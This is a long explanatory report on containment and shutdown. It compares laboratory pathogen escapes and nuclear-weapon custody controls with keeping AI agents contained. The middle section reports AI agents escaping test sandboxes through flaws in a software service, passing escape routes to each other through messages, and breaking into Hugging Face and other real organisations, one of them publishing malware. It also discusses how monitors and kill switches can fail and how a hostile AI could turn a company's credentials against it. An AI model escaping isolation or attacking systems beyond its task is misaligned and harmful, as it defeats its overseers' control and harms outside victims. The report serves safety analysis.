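| Filters | Sound filters and tight seals | They stay in place, but the fans no longer draw air through them |
| Interlocked doors | Working locks, and staff who don't prop the doors open | The locks usually release so that people can get out |
| Waste treatment | Heat or effective chemicals, and sound pipes | It stops, and the waste has to wait |
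| Dampers | A working spring | They close |

If the fans fail, the fail-safe dampers shut, but the airflow stops and the laboratory becomes a closed room that may leak slowly. No single door setting is safest for both containment and escape, since a lock that holds the pathogen in would also trap the staff.

### Power failures in Atlanta

On 8 June 2007, lightning struck in and around a new level 4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the U.S. public health agency, in Atlanta. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, construction workers on a neighbouring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and the CDC's building managers hadn't noticed. With the cable cut, the lightning tripped the building's circuit breakers.

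The open breakers cut off the grid supply and the CDC's backup generators at the same time. The emergency batteries could power little more than lighting, so the fans stopped, ending the inward airflow. Staff took about an hour to reset the breakers.

The laboratory hadn't opened yet and held no pathogens, so the outage did not endanger workers or the community, as CDC (2007) said in a statement the next month. The statement also described the several layers of containment in CDC's laboratories, but an outage in an empty laboratory can't show whether the other layers would have contained pathogens.

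In January 2008, construction work damaged the building's grounding again. Somebody saw it happen this time, but nobody repaired the cable until the following week. That July, a bird flew into a transformer and cut the grid supply to buildings with level 3 laboratories. One backup generator failed and caused problems in the others, and the fans stopped for about an hour.

During the design stage, some CDC engineers objected to the backup system because they wanted simple generators beside the new laboratory. The CDC instead chose a central plant that served much of the campus. After the 2007 outage, the agency reviewed the whole campus and concluded that central generators were cheaper and more reliable. That may be right on average, but the 2008 failure was the kind the engineers had feared. The CDC tested the generators every month and gave GAO studies of their theoretical reliability,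 but it couldn't document any real outage in which they had worked as designed.

GAO concluded that staff must test each layer separately, because containment can still hold after one layer has failed. The CDC now tests the grounding once a year, so a cut cable would go unnoticed for six months on average, which seems too long beside a building site. A small circuit that measured the cable continuously could raise the alarm the same day.

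### The drains at Pirbright

In 2007, the government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial shared a site at Pirbright, in the south of England. Both worked with live foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads very easily among farm animals. Merial gave its waste water an initial treatment, then piped it to the institute's plant for the final one. The water in the pipe might still contain live virus, so the pipe was part of the barrier.

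Investigators found cracks, displaced joints and tree roots in the pipes, according to GAO, and The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* adds that manhole covers weren't properly sealed. Heavy rain probably brought contaminated water to the surface, and vehicles may have carried contaminated mud off the site.

Nobody at Pirbright detected the leak. CIDRAP News' *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007) reports that the disease turned up on a nearby farm on 3 August. The government restricted livestock movement, and hundreds of animals had to be killed.

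Investigators were more certain that the outbreak began at Pirbright than about how the virus escaped. The House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills later wrote that the outbreak "almost certainly originated" there. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, judged it likely that water containing live virus had leaked from the drains into the soil, according to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007). The regulator thought the virus had probably entered the drains from Merial's side but couldn't say with certainty which laboratory was responsible, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). The local council decided there wasn't enough evidence to prosecute either laboratory.

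Regular inspection would have found tree roots in a pipe long before they caused a problem, but nobody inspected the pipes regularly. GAO reports that a disagreement over who should maintain a key pipe may have contributed. Both laboratories could have done their own jobs properly and still let the pipe decay.

After the outbreak, engineers relined the drains and laid new pipes with a second layer of containment. The site also began heat-treating laboratory waste before it entered the old drains. The heat treatment was probably the most useful change, because a cracked pipe matters much less when the water in it is already sterile.

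### Expired disinfectant in Lanzhou

The largest pathogen escape recorded this century came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, in mid-2019. The factory made a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from livestock. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) links the escape to 10,528 infections and gives the reported cause as expired disinfectant.

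Old disinfectant is a latent fault because it may look and smell fresh but leave the bacteria alive. A worker who pours it in on schedule can truthfully record the step as done. The factory needed to check the result, for example by trying to grow bacteria from a sample of the treated material. Without such a check, the first sign of failure was infection among people.

Infected staff have also carried pathogens out of laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues count 747 people exposed and 11 cases after the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing in 2004. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists a 2003 case in Taiwan from a level 4 laboratory. Filters and drains don't stop pathogens that leave this way, and an infected worker may keep going home for days before feeling ill.

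### What the statistics leave out

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must report any release to the government. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a total of 639 reports from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else.

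It is hard to say whether 91 a year is a lot. According to GAO, the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, while the number of people with approved access rose only from 8,335 to 10,365. If the number of reports had stayed the same over those four years, reports per laboratory would have fallen by 70 per cent, but reports per person by only 20 per cent. Neither figure measures how many hours people spent working with live pathogens, which is the exposure that matters. The count of laboratories is also imprecise, because one institution might register a suite of rooms as a single laboratory and another might register each room.

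Without a count of exposures, nobody can calculate a failure rate or compare laboratories. A rise in reports could mean worse containment, more work or more honest reporting. A laboratory with no reports may be very safe or may be failing to report incidents.

Texas A&M University agreed in 2008 to pay a $1 million fine after failing to report a laboratory worker's infection with *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis. The worker was exposed in February 2006. Her doctor at first thought she had flu, and more than two months passed before a laboratory confirmed the infection. Government inspectors visited 13 days after the exposure and had no way of knowing about it. GAO notes that institutions have reasons not to report such cases, including bad publicity and the risk of losing research money.

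Worldwide figures are even less reliable. Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. The United States accounted for 77 per cent of the infections, which probably reflects more complete reporting more than greater danger. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* says that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that every earlier list of such events is incomplete.

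The total depends heavily on the search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covered the years to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. The three extra years can hardly explain the difference, so the new search must have found many infections that the earlier one missed or left out.

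Most of the 309 infections also had little to do with high containment. Four-fifths came from moderate-risk pathogens, and half from a single type of *Salmonella*, much of it in teaching and hospital laboratories. Only three infections involved pathogens in the highest risk group. The 16 escapes are more relevant, but one of them, Lanzhou, accounts for more than 99 per cent of the human cases listed. A planner could therefore learn almost nothing about the next escape from an average over the 16.

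The reviews are more useful on causes. Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 escapes to procedural errors and one, Pirbright, to engineering, and found no stated cause for the other five. "Procedural error" is a broad category that includes the expired disinfectant in Lanzhou, but the pattern suggests that better filters alone wouldn't have prevented many of these escapes.

GAO judged the overall safety record of high-containment laboratories to be good. That may well be true, but GAO also found that no federal agency knew how many such laboratories the country had, and that there were no national standards for maintaining them. Building codes cover fire exits and wiring, and the government's biosafety manual is only advisory. The CDC's inspection budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million while the number of registered level 3 laboratories tripled. In a 2013 follow-up, GAO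 found that there were still no national standards.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and agents got out by exploiting flaws in that service.

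OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet. Around this time an internal team notices some forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test and decide they needn't stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software service, and shut it down |
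| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, stops the tests and blocks outside access |

The agents first got out 55 days before OpenAI contained them. The second route was open for 12 days, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

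Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alerts that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how the agents had been communicating. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review left out the warnings of May and June.

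OpenAI has monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI has since improved the monitors with the incident in mind. More alerts might not have been enough, since people saw the one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new default for the most severe alerts is that responders pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

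Stopping every copy of the model took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work on that family of models. On 29 July they found and shut down one more, little-used version. OpenAI needed nine days to find everything on its own machines, and an outside authority would probably need longer.

### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the check found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from a test run with an outside company, Irregular, and had broken into a real organisation's systems.

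The test machines were connected to the internet the whole time because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so there was no isolation to break through. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. As at Pirbright, two organisations relied on the same barrier and neither checked it.

The earliest incident was in April, so the gap had existed for at least about three months when Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In one incident, a model published malicious software on a public website for programmers, and it ran on 15 real systems. The website's own security removed it within about an hour, so the fastest detection came from an organisation that had no part in the test.

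The last barrier was the model's own judgement, which was unreliable. One model identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Another considered that its target might be real, but concluded that it wasn't. The newest stopped once it had good evidence that the target was real, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases.

Unlike most laboratory reports, Anthropic's includes a count of exposures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. The risk from an open connection may be much higher, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had one. The six break-ins also weren't all independent, because four came from attempts at the same test and hit the same company.

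Checking would have taken very little computer time. Before each run, a program on the test machine could have tried to contact an outside address and cancelled the run if the connection succeeded. At one second per check, all 141,006 checks would have taken about 39 hours. They would have caught Anthropic's open connection but not the flaws that OpenAI's agents found, because the network looked closed until somebody exploited those flaws.

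### Agents that search for gaps

An obvious weakness of the comparison with laboratories is that pathogens don't look for a way out. A cracked drain may do no harm for years, until heavy rain falls in a week when the water contains live virus. An AI agent with a difficult task, however, may try every connection it can find. If a single run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding an obscure gap, the chance that at least one run finds it is about 10 per cent after 100 runs and more than 99 per cent after 5,000.

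Agents can also share the routes they find. At OpenAI, they left messages in the shared software service, so a route that one discovered was soon available to others. An AI company can't expect a good record to continue, as a laboratory that maintains its equipment reasonably can, because next year's model may find gaps that this year's missed. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion and wants its own AI systems to attack its isolation continuously so that it finds new gaps first. This is a good idea if the attacking systems are at least as capable as the isolated model.

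AI companies have some advantages over laboratories. Their machines can record every command an agent gives, so investigators can reconstruct an escape almost minute by minute, whereas investigators at Pirbright never established for certain which laboratory had leaked. Agents also need computers to run on, while a few bacteria can start an epidemic without any equipment.

Both kinds of escape are hard to reverse. Vets ended the Pirbright outbreak partly by killing infected animals, and many pathogens die within hours or days outside a host. But a copied file of model weights doesn't weaken with time, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copy.

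A narrow connection would slow such copying. Over a fibre link of 10 gigabits a second, an agent could send out the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example in 27 minutes. Over a link physically limited to 1 megabit a second, it would need about 185 days. At that speed, it could have sent less than 7 per cent of the file in the 12 days that OpenAI's second gap was open. But a slow link wouldn't protect other companies from attack, because the commands may take up only a few kilobytes.

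That requires data to flow only one way, like the air in a high-containment laboratory. A data diode is a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can make it carry data backwards. The imagined data centre could set aside one hall for tests, cut its ordinary cables and bring in software through a diode. Staff would read the results on screens inside the hall. This would be inconvenient, and it would fail as soon as somebody plugged in a cable to save time. But the barriers that failed at OpenAI and Anthropic were software and settings, and a missing cable would have been much harder for either company's models to get around.

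If a test needs an outside connection, the site could copy the laboratory's dampers by adding a dead man's switch, a relay that breaks the connection if the signal from the monitoring system stops. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests like the ones that went wrong. People can forget that rule, but the relay would leave any unmonitored test without a connection. A false trigger would only interrupt the test.

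## Who holds the codes, keys and inventories

The reliability of a kill switch depends partly on who holds the hardware, who holds the codes and keys that control it, and who keeps the lists of where everything is. An unplugged cable isolates a machine only until someone with access to the room plugs it back in. A coded lock fails if the wrong person has the code, and it shuts everyone out if the only person who knew the code has died.

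Custody combines three powers, which can belong to different people. Possession means having the object, operation means being able to make it work, and a veto means being able to stop it. In the imagined data centre, the landlord possesses the accelerators and the AI company operates its agents on them. The landlord also has a veto, because his electrician can open the breakers. If the chips had embedded locks like Petrie's, the authoriser that signs the licences would have a veto too, without entering the building.

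Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear bombs in Europe on aircraft that German and Turkish pilots would fly. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with an inspection team. On one runway he found a loaded aircraft, ready to take off, guarded by a single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot left without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

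Members of the congressional atomic energy committee wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these bombs, according to a National Security Archive briefing reposted by OpEdNews. The pilot could already operate the weapon, and the United States could block its use only if one armed teenager shot accurately.

### Coded locks for the weapons in Europe

The remedy was a coded lock, the permissive action link (PAL). In The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things such a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

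1. Stop one deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or country that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly met the first aim. The last would need more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, which included naval aircraft on carriers in European waters. Its estimated cost was about $23 million, with installation complete in August 1964.

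The locks improved over the following decades:

| Type | Digits in the code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3, later more | On later versions, two people could each know half the code |
| Category A | 4 | An electromechanical switch for missiles |
| Category B | 4 | A crew could enter the code from the cockpit, and staff could change it |
| Category C | 6 | Lockout after too many wrong codes |
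| Category D | 6 | Several codes, including some for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 | A much longer code, with both lockout and disablement |

If a weapon allows ten attempts before lockout, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of guessing a 12-digit one. But a frightened crew who keep mistyping the code could disable their own weapon.

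Being able to change the code matters as much as its length. An officer who retires still remembers the old code, and a unit that received it during a crisis still has it afterward. Recoding the weapons makes the old code useless. Some later PALs also accept a shared code, which lets headquarters unlock a whole group of weapons with one message, but a leak of that code would expose them all.

### The fear that a lock would jam

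The armed forces resisted PALs for a long time. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who has studied their history, writes in a 2004 note, *The secret code is 00000000*, that the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent the use of nuclear weapons in a war.

Wiesner's memo addressed two versions of this worry. He thought the locks were too simple to make the weapons themselves less reliable. The code might fail to arrive, but troops needed an order to fire anyway, and the code could travel by the same route. If that seemed too risky, headquarters could give the code in advance to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as one without a lock, but also nearly as easy to misuse.

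PALs also benefited the generals. They wanted nuclear weapons near the West German border, where Soviet forces might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. Holding the codes further back made it less risky to put the weapons there.

Even so, the work took far longer than Wiesner's two years. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PALs, and installing the locks took another two years. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks. The Navy's missile submarines, which enemies were unlikely to capture and headquarters had trouble contacting, didn't get a comparable coded control until about 1997.

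This is a discouraging precedent for locks on AI chips. The weapons belonged to one government, the president had ordered the change, and the equipment was cheap. Ansari's estimate that chip locks could be widespread within eight years of a decision looks optimistic by comparison, although chipmakers replace their products much faster than armies replace warheads.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order for NATO didn't cover the Minuteman missiles, because they stood in silos in the United States, but they had locks anyway. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had dialled in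 any other digit. When Blair told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had insisted on the locks, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denied using eight zeros as a code for Minuteman missiles. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told a House committee that the code had "never been used to enable" one, meaning to prepare it to accept a launch command.

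Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition describes a panel with eight thumbwheels, normally set to 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on that panel, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 edition added a step in which the crew dialled in a code that came with the launch order. Without that code, the missiles would not respond. According to a 1977 Strategic Air Command history, the change was meant to remove the enabling code from the launch centre.

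The Air Force's denial may be literally true, but it doesn't contradict Blair's important claim, that the crew needed nothing from outside to unlock the missiles. The zeros may have been only the resting position of the thumbwheels, with the panel supplying another code when the crew turned the switch. Or the Air Force may have meant that no crew had ever enabled a missile for a wartime launch. The 1977 history supports Blair's claim, because the command could remove the code from the launch centre only if the code was there. His evidence is strongest for the 1970s, when he served and the manual was in use, and weaker for the 1960s.

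A lone officer still couldn't have started a war. HuffPost notes that a launch also involved keys turned at the same time, locked safes and verified launch codes. Commonplace Fun Facts (2020) reports that the Air Force told Congress that two separate launch centres must also send the command. The zeros removed one of several barriers, but it was the one that would still have worked if the crews had agreed to break the rules.

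Bellovin objects that Blair's column confuses two devices. A PAL is inside the warhead's protective barrier, while the Minuteman lock controlled the missile and so didn't protect a detached warhead. He isn't surprised by the zeros, though, given how much the Pentagon feared a malfunction.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) explains that the signal showing human intent can't be stored in a modern warhead, so a person has to enter it. The old Minuteman panel ignored this principle. For an AI kill switch, the principle should apply only to restarting. The control that stops the racks should be in the room, where the night staff can reach it, and the restart code should be kept somewhere else.

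### Two people, and what screening misses

At least two authorised people must be present for nearly any work on an American nuclear weapon. The Air Force's purpose, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, is to ensure that a person alone can't do something wrong or unauthorised. The equipment can enforce part of this rule. In a missile launch centre, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

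Blair says missile crews broke the rule for years by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force ignored it. The command then wanted fewer crews working more shifts, so it decided to officially let one officer sleep. That left the other officer effectively alone with the switch, so the unlock code had to be moved out of the room in 1977. Blair had campaigned for this change since 1974 because terrorists might seize a launch centre, but it seems to have happened because of a plan to save money.

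The armed forces also screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons. A commander certifies each person as reliable, and colleagues and supervisors are supposed to watch for drinking, debt or odd behaviour. Screening has limits. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* recounts that in 2014 the Air Force found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy. The same investigation uncovered cheating in the monthly certification exams, with some officers helping the colleagues they were meant to monitor, and 92 officers lost their certification.

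The two-person rule fails when both people in a pair would misuse the switch, which is more likely than the odds for a single pair suggest. Suppose a staff of 100 includes two such people. One randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance of being those two. But if the whole staff works every night in 50 random pairs, the two will be paired about once every 99 nights. If staff can swap shifts, the two can work together whenever they like. A data centre that uses the rule should therefore at least control who swaps with whom, and draw the members of each pair from different employers or departments.

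Another precaution is to deny access to people who know how a system could be misused. "Sigma 14" clearance covers information on how somebody might misuse a nuclear weapon, and a current Department of Defense directive bars people with that clearance from two-person teams that could reach one. An AI company could copy this cheaply by keeping the engineers who study weaknesses in its shutdown system off the teams that guard it.

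### Six warheads that nobody recognised

On 29 August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles should have been unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. Nobody accounted for the warheads for 36 hours, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007).

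Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* notes that four groups were supposed to check the missiles before the flight. An account on doc.surf shows how the handovers failed:

| Stage | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Storage | Staff had begun inspecting the missiles when a transport crew arrived early |
| Transport | The crew towed the missiles away without inspecting them or asking whether anyone had |
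| Munitions control | The centre approved the loading at 9:25 a.m. without confirming the inspection |
| Overnight parking | The loaded bomber stood for 15 hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require |
| Before take-off | A flight officer looked closely at the six missiles under the right wing, and all six were harmless |

Loading had taken eight hours, so the warheads spent about 23 of the 36 hours on the ground at their home base, where the people responsible for them could have noticed.

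The flight officer checked the missiles under only one wing, and all six live missiles were under the other because whoever made the mistake had taken a whole rack of six from storage. Checking one wing had a one in two chance of missing them, however closely he looked. If the live missiles had been scattered at random among the 12, inspecting any six would have missed them all only once in 924 times. Checking one missile under each wing would have been enough to find a live one.

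Minot's staff had also become less careful about labels. They had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. A data centre technician cutting power to the agents' racks in a hurry would also depend on labels. If they were out of date, he might switch off the hospital's records and leave the agents running. The hospital would probably report the mistake within minutes, whereas the one at Minot took longer to notice.

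The U.S. Air Force investigated and found that the bomb wing had broken the safety rules. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that two colonels and a maintenance commander lost their posts. A Defense Science Board task force looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that more than three years later, the board found progress but advised the Air Force to inspect its bomber and missile units less often. This advice makes some sense because Minot had enough checks on paper, and another would have helped only if somebody had carried it out.

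Coded locks on the warheads could not have revealed the mistake, because they control who can use a weapon but don't track its location. The Center for Public Integrity lists a separate 2006 failure in which the Air Force lost track of nuclear weapon components.

### Locks that another country controls

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the world's third-largest stockpile of nuclear weapons was on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine possessed the weapons but couldn't operate them, because they depended on codes and a command system that Russia controlled. Ukraine's soldiers could presumably have prevented a launch from their territory by disconnecting the missiles, so each country had a veto over launches. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons to be destroyed.

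The codes kept the weapons locked while the two countries negotiated. They might not have worked forever, because a country with skilled engineers can eventually rebuild the weapons it holds. A lock on a stolen AI chip likewise protects best if someone uses the delay to find the chip.

After 2001, American officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons out of the hands of terrorists. Their lawyers saw obstacles, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks would contain a hidden kill switch. Pakistan already held its weapons and could operate them, and it didn't want to give the United States a veto over their use. The United States instead spent about $100 million on help such as helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistan is thought to have developed its own coded locks.

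A government that bought locked AI chips would have the same worry. Publishing the design would help the buyer check for hidden functions, but the buyer would still have to trust that the factory had followed it.

The United States got around a similar problem with France in the 1970s. A treaty limited what it could share, so French scientists described their own work on locks and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong. France ended up with locks its own engineers had designed. Few countries could design an advanced AI chip, but several could build the separate device that holds the keys, and a buyer who holds one of the keys has less to fear from the lock.

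### What the list leaves out

In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room at a Food and Drug Administration laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Tests showed that two still contained live virus. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, were supposed to have the virus. Nobody had reported the vials missing because they weren't on any inventory.

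An inventory can list objects that are missing or omit objects that are present. Auditors can detect theft and loss by picking entries from the list and looking for the objects. To find unlisted objects, they have to start from the shelves and check each one against the records.

For the imagined data centre, the first check takes fairly little work. If somebody had removed one rack's worth of accelerators, 72 of the 14,400, and spread the gaps around the site, an auditor who looked for about 600 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But this check would never reveal a rack that somebody had installed without recording it, and such a rack could keep agents running after staff had opened every breaker on their plan. To find one, two people would need perhaps a day to walk through the halls and compare every rack with the list.

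Between audits, a seal on a cabinet of backup keys can show that somebody has opened it, though it won't keep anyone out. Its value depends on how often people check it. With monthly inspections, a theft would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, and a skilled thief might leave the seal looking untouched. If a copy of a key is missing or suspect, it is better to assume it has been stolen and replace the key.

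Model weights are harder to track than racks or vials, because an inventory can show every authorised copy in place while a stolen one runs elsewhere. Records of who read the file are more useful than a count of the copies.

### One key holder or five

AI chips would need Petrie's licences to keep running, so the system depends on who holds the key that signs them. If a single official holds it, the chips stop when he loses it, and anyone who bribes, threatens or deceives him can get a forged licence. Even careful people can lose a key or code. President Carter reportedly left his nuclear identification codes in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, and the FBI took President Reagan's along with his clothes after he was shot in 1981.

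A quorum divides the power to sign licences among *n* holders, *m* of whom must sign each one. An attacker has to corrupt *m* holders to forge a licence. Losing *n* − *m* + 1 holders prevents any licence from being issued, because too few remain to sign. If three of five holders must sign, an attacker has to corrupt three to forge a licence, and losing three blocks licensing.

The table assumes that, over the life of the chips, each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being lost without a replacement and a separate 5 per cent chance of being suborned, all independently:

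| Signatures needed | Losses that block a licence | Holders to suborn for a forgery | Chance of a block | Chance of a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| One of five | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Two of five | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five holders makes both loss and forgery about 43 times less likely than with a single holder. Giving five people a copy of the same key (the "one of five" row) is a common way to guard against loss, but it makes forgery more than four times as likely as with one holder.

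The number of holders an attacker needs for forgery and the number needed for blocking always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of holders. With five holders, raising one threshold by one therefore lowers the other by one. Raising both requires more holders. If four of seven holders must approve, an attacker would need four people for either forgery or blocking.

Holders can also block on purpose, by refusing to sign. In a three-of-five scheme, three holders who think a model is dangerous can stop the chips by doing nothing. Under a four-of-five rule, two could do it. People who worry more that the switch will fail when needed than that it will trigger falsely should prefer the higher threshold, while a hospital that runs on the same chips would want the lower one. The voting rule that Mickens and colleagues propose works the same way. If five of seven administrators must agree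 to loosen the restrictions on a model, any three can keep them in place.

These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that all five are compromised together, for example through a flaw in a device they all bought from the same maker, the chance of a forgery under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent. Servers would have to sign the licences automatically, so five organisations whose servers share one administrator would amount to a single holder. Five agencies of one government would offer little more protection against an order from its president.

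Frequent licences expose a lost key sooner than a code kept for emergencies does. A holder who has lost his key will miss a signature within hours, and the others can replace him while four remain. If the quorum only had to send a shutdown command, two holders could lose their keys and nobody would know until the command was needed. Such a group should sign a harmless test message every month.

Petrie's chips also have no code that staff can change, because their public keys are hard-wired. Nuclear weapons have had changeable codes since the Category B lock. When a holder leaves, the authoriser could divide the matching secret key into new shares, but a thief who has already put the whole key together can sign licences for that batch of chips for as long as they work. A second public key, wired in beside the first and kept in reserve, would let the authoriser recover once, provided that the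 chips had a secure way to stop accepting licences signed with the stolen key.

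## Who may order an AI shutdown

A technician at the imagined data centre can open a rack's breaker in a second, but he will usually wait for an order from someone with authority. Having access to the switch or its key doesn't give him the right to shut down somebody else's machines.

A shutdown takes five steps. Someone judges that there is an emergency, someone gives the order, the person at the switch checks that the order is genuine, that person uses the switch, and someone confirms that the hardware has stopped. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 77 per cent of the time. The delays also add up, so a fast breaker helps little if the decision takes a week.

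### When the owner doesn't act

A shutdown order has to pass through the fewest people inside the company that runs the model, because a company needs nobody's permission to stop its own system. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of systems it classes as high-risk to include a stop button or similar control for the people overseeing them. OpenAI wants to take people out of the first steps. After the Hugging Face break-in, it set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. That would save time but cause more false triggers, and it works only on machines OpenAI controls.

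Governments come in when the company doesn't act. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why it might not:

- It is unwilling, for commercial or legal reasons.
- It is unable, because the system is acting on its own.
- The system has turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

Colgan and colleagues point out that the four are not independent, because a hostile AI system would try to bring about all of them. If they were independent, all four would be very unlikely to occur at once.

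### Why American officials couldn't lawfully cut the power in time

The Brown University paper's main legal finding is that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly. According to Heatmap News, the rules for the grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, and they don't address the possibility that something inside a computing facility could harm people thousands of miles away. A utility can normally cut off a customer who doesn't pay or who endangers the grid, but a data centre full of rogue agents may pay its bills and draw power normally.

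*The President and the Power Grid* describes the federal government's best-known emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines in a war or an emergency. A lawyer could argue that the department may also order a disconnection, but the utility might well want a court to settle that before it cut the power.

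The legal powers to force a network disconnection instead have similar problems. Colgan and colleagues call them ill-suited, untested, or both. The Communications Act of 1934, for example, lets a president close wire communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. No president has used it to take part of the internet offline, and it isn't clear that a company's runaway agent would count as a war or the threat of one.

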